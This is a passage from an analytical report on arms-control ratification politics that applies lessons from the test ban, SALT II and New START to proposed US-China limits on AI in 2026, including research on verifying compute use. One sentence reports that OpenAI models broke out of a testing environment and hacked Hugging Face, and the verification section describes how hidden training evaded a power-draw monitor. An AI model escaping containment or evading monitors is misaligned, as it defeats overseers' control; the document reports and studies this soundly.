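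The number of opponents rose by 12 to 14 between June and the end of September, while Kyl and Paul Coverdell of Georgia arranged briefings for their colleagues. Some Republicans thought the turning point was a lunch on 21 September at which James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, described the treaty's flaws. Schlesinger later spent half an hour with Susan Collins, a wavering moderate from Maine, and helped her decide to oppose the treaty. Lott said Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone else had. Two weeks after the lunch, Schlesinger signed the former defence secretaries' letter, which was mainly about the reliability of American warheads. If he made the same case in private, most of the late converts were responding to a concern that better monitoring could not have addressed.

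The most promising conditional opponents were among the 24 Republicans who signed the letter asking for a delay. With all 45 Democrats in favour, the treaty needed 22 Republicans, and four voted for it. The other 18 would have had to come almost entirely from the signers. The treaty would have needed 18 of the 24 signers if none of the four had signed the letter, or 18 of the other 20 if all four had.

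Many of these senators had more than one doubt, which made such a high share harder to reach. Suppose, with invented figures, that better monitoring would have satisfied 80 per cent of the 24 signers about cheating, and further evidence 80 per cent about the stockpile. If the two doubts were independent, about 15 would have been satisfied on both, which is too few. The senators had also heard little about monitoring. According to Dunlop and du Preez, the Foreign Relations Committee held one day of hearings on the treaty and heard from no scientists about how well the treaty's monitoring network could detect tests.

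Eight years later monitoring had improved a great deal, but the count had hardly changed. In October 2007 Democrats tried to add a statement to the annual defence bill that the Senate should ratify the treaty. Kyl collected the signatures of 41 Republicans against the statement, enough to hold the treaty to 59 votes. Some of them may have objected only to putting the statement in a defence bill, so the signatures don't prove that all 41 were firm opponents of the treaty. Richard Lugar said that month that the treaty's prospects were poor, largely because he had seen no change in the constituencies that had debated it the last time.

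Former officials changed their positions more than senators did. Frank Carlucci and Melvin Laird, two of the six former defence secretaries who signed the 1999 letter, supported ratification by 2009, as did Henry Kissinger, who had also opposed the treaty in 1999. In a 2008 newspaper article, Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn called for a bipartisan review of improvements in monitoring and stockpile maintenance. They evidently thought senators needed reassurance about both. Retired officials no longer had to face party leaders or primary voters, so it was easier for them to change their minds.

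### The SALT II counts

SALT II had fewer committed opponents. While the negotiators were still at work, Time's *Coming Closer to SALT II* reported that about 40 senators generally favoured an agreement and at least 20 were resolutely against one. In the spring of 1979 Alan Cranston of California, the Democrats' chief vote counter, made a fuller count, which Time published:

| Position | Senators |
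|---|---|
| Strongly for | 40 |
| Leaning for | 10 |
| Undecided | 20 |
| Likely against | 10 |
| Firmly against | 20 |

With 20 firm opponents, the treaty could in principle have won 80 votes. If the leaning senators voted as Cranston expected, it had 50 votes and needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators, while its opponents had 30 and needed only four of the undecided to block it.

The White House had faced similar odds a few months earlier. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, quotes a memo that Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, wrote two days after the elections of November 1978. She thought Carter had to keep the votes he had and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. If she was aiming for 67 votes, she was counting on 47 supporters and about 29 opponents. The opponents would then have needed five of the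 undecided senators to block the treaty.

By both counts, the treaty would fail if about a fifth of the undecided senators had an objection that Carter could not meet. Doubts about monitoring could easily have been that objection. John Glenn, who made his own vote depend on verification, thought the count was even less settled than Cranston did, and put 30 or 35 senators "in the iffy column". Glenn voted no in the Foreign Relations Committee, which approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6. A yes from him would have made the result 10 to 5, exactly the two thirds that the full Senate required, though the committee wasn't a representative sample of the Senate.

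If Carter had resolved Glenn's doubts about telemetry, he might have won Glenn's vote and a few others. Time thought that Glenn's opposition could sway several undecided senators. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that SALT was so complicated it "hurts your head", and that most senators looked for a colleague they could trust. The White House expected several of them to follow Sam Nunn.

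Carter could also lose a fifth of the undecided senators over other objections. In December 1979 Nunn and 18 colleagues wrote to Carter about "the ongoing slippage in America's comparative military position". If none of them was among Cranston's 20 firm opponents, 14 of the 19 would have been enough to block the treaty. According to Kreps and colleagues, Nunn had concerns about verification, but his main priority was the defence budget. Better monitoring might have been necessary to win over the undecided senators, but it would not have been enough.

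There is also some reason to think the treaty could have passed with the monitoring it had. Dan Caldwell, who studied the ratification debate, believed that the Senate would have approved it in mid or late August 1979, when the United States had not yet replaced the Iranian listening posts. His judgement is hard to check, because the Senate took no formal vote in August and informal polls later in the year were discouraging, though relations with Moscow did deteriorate that autumn.

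### Why some presidents pay more for votes

Kreps and colleagues explain why Carter had to offer so much more than Nixon had for a similar treaty. They use a formal model in which a politician weighs military strength against everything else a country could spend its resources on. If a country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and its rival devotes *r*, the politician's payoff is

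*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for other purposes. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about that share. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

In an invented example, each country spends 10 per cent of its resources on the military, and a treaty would cut both to 5 per cent. A moderate senator with a *g* of 0.4 gets a payoff of 1.10 without the treaty and 1.15 with it if the rival complies. If the rival cheats by still spending 10 per cent, the payoff is about 1.08, which is worse than no treaty. This senator should vote yes if the chance of compliance is at least 25 per cent.

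A dovish president with a *g* of 0.225 gets about 1.01 without the treaty and 1.03 with it even if the rival cheats, because the president wanted to cut military spending anyway. Senators therefore can't treat this president's signature as evidence that the treaty is safe, as they could if a hawkish president signed it.

The model also allows for party politics by giving a senator from the opposing party a bonus, *b*, for denying the president a victory. In the same example, this bonus changes how sure of compliance the senator has to be.

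| Senator | *g* | *b* | Chance of compliance needed for a yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, no partisan motive | 0.4 | 0 | 25% |
| Moderate, some partisan motive | 0.4 | 0.025 | 62.5% |
| Hawk, no partisan motive | 0.8 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Moderate, strong partisan motive | 0.4 | 0.06 | Even certainty is not enough |

A hawk with no interest in party advantage and a moderate with some interest in it would vote the same way on this treaty. Kreps and colleagues likewise conclude from the full model that it is hardly possible to distinguish hawkishness from partisan bias by votes alone. Better verification could win over either senator by making compliance more certain, but not the last senator, who values the partisan bonus more than a treaty that Moscow keeps perfectly.

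Doves can overcome their disadvantage by winning the support of a hawkish specialist, whom other senators trust to judge whether a treaty is safe. In return, the specialist can ask for concessions, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the ratification premium. Other senators can still learn from the specialist's support, even though the president made concessions to get it, because the specialist would have demanded more for a dangerous treaty.

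Nixon gave up little to get the first SALT agreements through the Senate, which approved each by 88 votes to 2. He promised the military new submarines and bombers, but Henry Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter resisted Nunn's demand for higher defence spending for months, but in December 1979 he announced an increase of about 4 per cent.

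Barack Obama promised far more money to win support for New START. He pledged $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex when he sent the treaty to the Senate in 2010, and by November he had raised this to about $85 billion over ten years. His officials contacted Kyl at least 30 times, because other Republicans had in effect left the negotiations to him. Kyl withdrew his support that month anyway, and the administration turned to Bob Corker of Tennessee, who accepted the same package.

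In the model, good monitoring should reduce the premium, since it makes a treaty safer whoever signs it. But Nunn and Kyl bargained mainly for weapons spending, and Obama also assured senators that New START would not restrict missile defence. Critics did complain that Obama had compromised on ways to check compliance. Still, the main concessions that Carter and Obama made after signing their treaties concerned American forces, which suggests that undecided senators wanted these most. The bargaining probably understates how much some senators cared about verification, because the presidents could make these concessions without reopening talks with Moscow, whereas stricter inspections would have required its consent.

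### Party and ideology in the roll calls

Kreps and colleagues also list how each party voted on the test ban and the main arms treaties with Moscow. Democratic support never fell below 83 per cent, while Republican support varied much more.

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-ballistic missiles, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% |
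| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% |
| START II, 1993 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 87–4 | 91% |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 32% |

Republican support for arms treaties follows the president's party more closely than the strength of verification. Republicans voted unanimously for the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification of its own, but about a third voted for New START, which had inspections. The gap between the parties was much wider after the Cold War than in 1963.

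In *Treaty-Making and Partisan Politics* (2006), James DeLaet and James Scott studied this pattern in Senate arms control votes from 1960 to 2001. They found that party had become more important over time. They also considered how vulnerable senators were at the next election.

Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, examined the votes on the test ban and New START in more detail. He used national polls to estimate support for each treaty in each state. For New START, he modelled the answers of 2,809 people by sex, age, race and education, along with their state's income and past presidential vote. He then applied the model to census figures to estimate opinion in each state. He tested whether state opinion, membership of the Foreign Relations Committee and a senator's ideology predicted the senator's vote. He measured ideology on a scale from liberal to conservative,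 based on all of a senator's recorded votes.

Ideology was by far the best predictor of votes. Among the 97 senators who voted on New START, the coefficient for conservatism was −8.1 (standard error 3.1), so more conservative senators were clearly less likely to vote yes. The coefficient for state opinion was 0.1 (standard error 0.8), indistinguishable from zero. The test ban results were similar, with coefficients of −7.3 for conservatism and 0.4 for state opinion. State opinion did predict votes when Jeong left ideology out, because conservative states tend to elect conservative senators. He concluded that voters influence treaties indirectly, by choosing senators who already share their views.

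Other research disagrees about how much of this opposition comes from conviction. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) attributes the opposition to New START mainly to polarisation and elections, with ideology a less complete explanation. Obama held the vote after the 2010 midterm elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty, even though the delay had not improved its inspections. By contrast, William Bendix and Jeong found that members of Congress sponsor foreign policy bills in line with their ideology under presidents of either party, according to the Niskanen Center's *Why Foreign Policy Is Still Bipartisan*. If members were mainly reacting to the president's party, the bills they sponsor should change when the other party takes the White House.

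None of these studies can show that senators were insincere about verification. A conservative senator might vote no because conservatives dislike limits on American weapons, or because they trust Moscow less and so honestly demand more proof of compliance. Both explanations predict the same vote. Kyl (1999) made a version of this objection in *The Real Story*, a newspaper article published a week after the test ban's defeat. He mocked people who searched for hidden political motives and quoted the remark attributed to Freud that sometimes a cigar is just a cigar.

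But a senator with sincere doubts may still not be persuadable. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, quotes the scientist Jerome Wiesner, who wrote in the early 1960s that some Western experts feared Soviet deceit so much that he could not imagine a level of inspection that would reassure them. Miller thought that the founders of arms control theory had put great effort into inspection schemes and very little into building political coalitions, and that domestic politics had since held back arms control at least as much as any other obstacle. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule through executive agreements, which do not need Senate consent. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that Obama used far fewer treaties than earlier presidents but about as many executive agreements.

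### What the public thought

Polls give little sign that arguments about Soviet or Russian cheating decided the public's view of these treaties, though such arguments seem well suited to a public that distrusts Moscow. Most Americans favoured the test ban in 1999, even as opponents called it unverifiable. Jeong estimated that a majority supported New START in every state, from about 57 per cent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 per cent in Hawaii and Connecticut.

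These polls are a weak test of how persuasive the argument is, because the pollsters did not ask people for their reasons. CNN told respondents that the two presidents had signed a treaty to reduce nuclear weapons and asked whether the Senate should vote for it, without mentioning inspections or cheating. Someone who said yes might have changed their mind after hearing that Russia could hide warheads.

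Few people were following the debate closely enough to hear such arguments. In a Pew survey in December 2010, 52 per cent said they had heard a little about New START and 31 per cent had heard nothing. Republican leaders did not clearly move their own voters either. Republican support for the treaty was 59 per cent in CNN's poll just before Kyl came out against holding a vote that year and 50 per cent a month later, a fall that Jeong found was small enough to be chance.

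The main audience for the verification argument was therefore probably other senators, whom Kyl's group lobbied in private. According to the Washington Examiner, 16 of the 17 Republican senators facing re-election in 2000 told the group they would be happy to see the test ban defeated in 1999, so that it would not become a campaign issue. They would have had less reason to want an early vote if they had expected the charge that the treaty was unverifiable to win over voters.

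## Is verification the reason US leaders give for opposing limits on AI?

American leaders who oppose limits on artificial intelligence (AI) usually give reasons other than verification. They tend to say that the danger is exaggerated or that the United States must stay ahead of China. Some also ask whether China would stop if the United States did, which better verification could help to answer. The firmest demands for verification come from people who want an agreement. No AI treaty has come before the Senate, so there are no votes to compare with what senators and officials have said.

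### Trump's objections

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts several replies President Trump made over the next few days. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. On 14 September he called the fears "a hoax" in a phone call to a conference. The same day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

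Trump took this position at the United Nations on 22 September. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming, which he has often called a hoax. He conceded that "we have to be careful".

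None of these objections depends on whether inspectors could catch cheating. If the danger is a hoax, an agreement would sacrifice growth for no benefit, even with perfect monitoring.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected for a different reason. On 13 September he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also said that a company whose products enabled a damaging cyberattack could face huge legal claims, so its wish to slow down was partly self-interested. If Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening, he said, it could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei had argued that one company acting alone would achieve too little because its competitors would carry on.

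Vice President JD Vance had objected to regulation long before this dispute. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*).

The administration has also resisted rules at home, where checking compliance is much easier because officials can inspect American companies. Trump revoked Joe Biden's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that let companies choose whether the government reviewed their new models. Fear of China could be part of the reason, since rules that bound only American companies might help Chinese ones catch up. But that same month the administration used export control law to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could bypass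 their cybersecurity safeguards. Trump seems more willing to accept limits that he can impose and lift himself.

### Would China stop too?

Vance came closest to an objection about compliance in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar point on 15 September 2026, when he said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters). But Johnson added that AI companies could regulate themselves, which is a reason to reject rules even if China accepted them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent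 said that the companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

These remarks combine two possibilities: China might refuse to pause, or it might agree and then cheat. Verification helps only with the second, because an open refusal is already visible. Vance and Johnson were mainly worried about the United States stopping alone. A pause that bound both countries would address that worry if the United States could verify China's compliance, but neither man said in those remarks that he would accept one.

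China might well refuse to agree to limits on AI. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Qi quotes Chinese experts who thought that both sides of that debate wanted to contain China, and who read Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect the American lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington would have to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Senators criticised SALT II for leaving Moscow ahead in heavy missiles, and Chinese leaders could make the same complaint about a freeze that left the United States ahead in AI.

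In the Senate, distrust of China does not follow party lines. Semafor asked three senators in May 2026 about the administration's plan for AI talks with Beijing. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the plan and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the most doubtful, saying he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected talks to involve the theft of intellectual property. Monitoring could show whether China was keeping an agreement, but it would not stop Chinese officials from learning American secrets during the talks, and intrusive inspections might expose more of them.

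| Speaker | Date | Reason given | Could verification answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | February 2025 | Too much regulation could kill the industry | No |
| Vance | May 2025 | China might not pause | Yes, if China agreed to a pause |
| Blumenthal | May 2026 | China may be untrustworthy and steal technology | Only the first part |
| Sacks | 13 September 2026 | Companies want rules that hold back rivals, and can slow down by themselves | No |
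| Trump | 14 September 2026 | The danger is a hoax | No |
| Johnson | 15 September 2026 | A moratorium would give up the lead over China | Yes, if China stopped too |
| Trump | 22 September 2026 | Global control would stifle growth | No |

### The case for staying ahead

The best argument against a slowdown is that leading in AI is itself a security interest. Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that American dominance in AI was critical to military defence (Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*). Technology investors and executives had argued the same for years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had written that the greatest risk of AI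 was Chinese global dominance. Transformer notes that the people who make this argument benefit from it, though that doesn't make it false.

If a modest lead in AI could give one country a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare, a country that cheated might win before the other side could respond. Someone who thinks an AI project could overtake its rivals in a few months has reason to doubt Harold Brown's assumption that the United States would notice serious cheating in time. People who argue for staying ahead can therefore also demand very good verification.

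A simple calculation separates the people whom verification could persuade from the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader scores a continued race at 60 out of 100, a pause that both countries keep at 80, and a pause that China secretly breaks at 10. If *c* is the chance that China complies, the leader should prefer the pause when

80*c* + 10(1 − *c*) > 60

which requires *c* to be above about 71 per cent. If better monitoring gave enough warning to limit the damage from cheating, and so raised the score for a broken pause from 10 to 40, a 50 per cent chance would be the threshold. But a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax might score even a pause that China keeps at 50, below the race, and no amount of monitoring would make that leader prefer it.

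The disagreement is then largely about how dangerous the race is. Critics of the race answer Vance that the leader may lose control of what it builds. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, writes that OpenAI, a leading American AI company, disclosed such a case in July. Its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. A country that leads the race would meet such failures first, but it might also have more time to fix them if it used its lead to do so.

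### The senators who asked for verification

On 23 September 2026, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump before his meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The signers included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. They wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. They wrote that the talks should cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", along with standards for testing, monitoring of models and human control over autonomous systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the letter at length.

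The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They did not want safeguards at home to wait for Beijing, and they admitted they were unsure how consistently China applied its rules on testing and registering AI. They pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on nuclear limits that each could verify. House Democrats had sent a similar request for talks five days earlier (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026)).

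These senators have a good argument, because an unverified promise would be hard to assess and rivals that distrust each other need an agreement they can check more than friends do. But 17 senators are only about a quarter of the 67 a treaty would need, and no Republican signed. The letter also did not specify how much verification would be enough. Its signers might accept imperfect monitoring, as most Democrats did with the test ban, or they might split once they saw the terms.

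### The executives' conditions

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development (The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026)). Critics called the signers naive about China and asked why they did not stop work themselves.

In a more detailed essay in September, Amodei asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models and to give independent evaluators complete access. Because voluntary action by one company would not be enough, he wanted democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.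 Altman told an interviewer that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's idea of a pause depends on leading laboratories in several countries, in practice both the United States and China, stopping together, "subject to effective verification". The reason it gives is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

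The conditions make sense, but they let a company support a pause in principle and keep building as long as no one meets them. A company could use verification much as President Nixon planned to use on-site inspection, as a condition the other side would refuse. One part of Amodei's proposal offers a check on this, because a company can open its laboratory to outside evaluators without waiting for China.

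Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, thought the fears were overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so a slowdown would probably hurt its business. An executive can also have a financial interest in a slowdown, as Sacks said of Anthropic, and neither interest shows whether the executive is right.

### What Washington and Beijing announced

The United States and China began planning AI talks after Trump visited Beijing in the spring of 2026. Bessent said then that the talks would cover "best practices" for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Before the UN General Assembly in September, more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. The United States and China both declined to support them.

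Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September without reaching a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*. They did agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' almost identical announcements, which give the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither passage mentions verification or sets any limits on AI that could be verified.

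Before the next meeting, in November, Bessent said that the US and China would keep competing but had to reduce the risk of misunderstandings. The dialogue would let them share methods for testing AI and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). An alert channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own incidents, so it would not reveal any that a government chose to hide.

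Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

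The most specific commitment came a day later from Bessent, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). More than a week after that, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026). Without an explanation, there is no agreed way to tell whether either army is complying.

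### How far the five tests apply

Critics' own words are the best evidence so far. Trump has not said that he would reject a verifiable agreement with China, but his stated reasons for opposing limits would apply to one, as would Sacks's. By contrast, a mutual pause with good monitoring would resolve Vance's question about China. He has other objections to regulation, though, so this might not change his position.

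Opponents of limits on AI have proposed few ways to verify them. A senator worried mainly about Chinese cheating might be expected to say what monitoring would make a limit acceptable, as John Glenn did for Soviet missile tests. The closest proposal is a bill from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, that would require advanced chips to have location tracking and exporters to report chips that went astray or were tampered with. A House committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to add Cotton's to the annual defence bill (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

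The bill has support from both parties and shows real interest in monitoring. But it aims to keep American chips out of China, and it does not limit what the United States may build. Cotton wanted, as with his 2017 bill on the test ban's sensors, to monitor other countries without accepting a mutual limit.

Industry groups wrote to congressional leaders in September asking them to leave the tracking bill out of the defence bill. OpenAI and Google belong to the council that led the groups, although Altman and Hassabis had backed a slowdown. Membership does not prove that either company wanted the bill stopped. Roll Call describes Anthropic as an exception to the industry's lobbying.

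Consistency is harder to judge because senators have not voted on any treaty limiting AI. The understandings of September and November were announcements by the two governments, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Trump accepted the military understanding without any known way to check it, which suggests that he does not always require verification. But that commitment may require the United States to give up very little, so it is as weak a comparison as the Moscow Treaty of 2002.

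Trump's record on nuclear arms does not settle the matter. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, according to a letter published by Senator Merkley's office (2026). But Russia had already suspended its participation in verification, so he gave up less monitoring than the treaty provided for.

Democrats have an interest in criticising Trump whatever he does. After the Beijing summit, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, said he had failed to advance American technological leadership. Four months later the two asked him to consider a mutual pause. On the day of their letter, Warren appeared beside the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who accused Trump of handing China the technology to win the AI race. A senator can consistently want to deny China chips and want a treaty with it, since fewer chips might make Beijing more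 willing to negotiate. But Beijing could equally take the restrictions as proof that the treaty was meant to hold it back.

Nobody can yet say whether better monitoring would change opponents' minds, because neither government has tested a system for checking an AI limit. Trump's position did soften somewhat in 2026. In mid-September he wanted himself to be the only guardrail, but by late November he had accepted "minimum guardrails" with China. He still rejected global rules on the day he accepted these. Nothing in the announcements suggests that better monitoring caused the change, and diplomacy is the likelier explanation.

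Few of the opponents have suffered much for their position. Trump's defiance of the technology executives also served the interests of Huang, whose company was the largest maker of AI chips, and Republicans in Congress had little reason to contradict a president of their own party. Amodei took a clearer risk. Trump singled him out by name in a post that reminded AI companies of the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

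## Would better AI verification technology win over opponents?

Better verification tools would probably win over some opponents of limits on AI, mainly those who would accept a limit if they could be sure China was keeping it too. Better tools would do little to persuade people who think the danger is exaggerated or that growth matters more. As of late 2026, governments can find large data centres from space, but they have no proven way to show a rival what the chips inside are computing.

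### What inspectors could check

Most proposals rely on monitoring chips, because training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips but not algorithms. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to confirm both that a country's declared AI work matches its description and that the country isn't doing undeclared work, in known data centres or hidden ones.

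Large data centres are the easiest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such sites need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. New chips are also fairly easy to follow because only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and the machines that print them. An agreement could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries, physical inspection and power monitoring highly for a treaty, partly because international inspectors already account for nuclear material in similar ways.

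Checking what the chips compute is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and analyse the results in a separate facility that both sides had checked. For AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues expected only limited verification even after five years. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November on human involvement in military decisions belongs to this category.

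Researchers have begun to test some of the equipment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23 hours of its work. In this approach, the operator declares what the chip will do, such as answering users' questions, the inspector records the current that this work draws, and a program flags anything that looks different. The program caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

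The method works only if the inspector's first recording is clean. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm to warn the inspector. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

Other tools are further from use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record the traffic of a cluster of chips, but the gateway is only a design. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could eventually make their checks proof against evasion by combining six largely independent methods. Three of these are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against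 a determined government. The other three use security features in the chips, taps on the network and sensors such as Kimpson's. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round these until researchers make substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also calls for more research and testing that both countries can trust.

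Hidden sites are the biggest weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave around a million unaccounted for. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

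The importance of hidden sites depends on the limit. Four draft agreements would ban training runs above a set number of calculations. The strictest, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets the limit at 10²⁴, and the two loosest set it at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the limit, assuming that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

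| Chips at the secret site | Could others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless the owner conceals it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, because it is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal with a limit of 10²⁷ but much less with one of 10²⁴. Better algorithms also let developers achieve the same results with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and finding smaller sites. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that developers can also give a model new abilities without another training run, by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

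### Monitoring that reassures one side can endanger the other

Better sensors help only if both governments let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why governments often refuse.

In the model, one state could secretly arm while another watches it. In each period they bargain over disputed issues worth 1. Cheating costs the watched state *k* and has a probability *λ* of producing the new weapons in that period. If it hasn't produced them, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. A deal can hold only if

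*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, *G* is what the watched state would gain from the weapons, and *δ* is the value of the next period relative to this one. The left side is the benefit a cheating state would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

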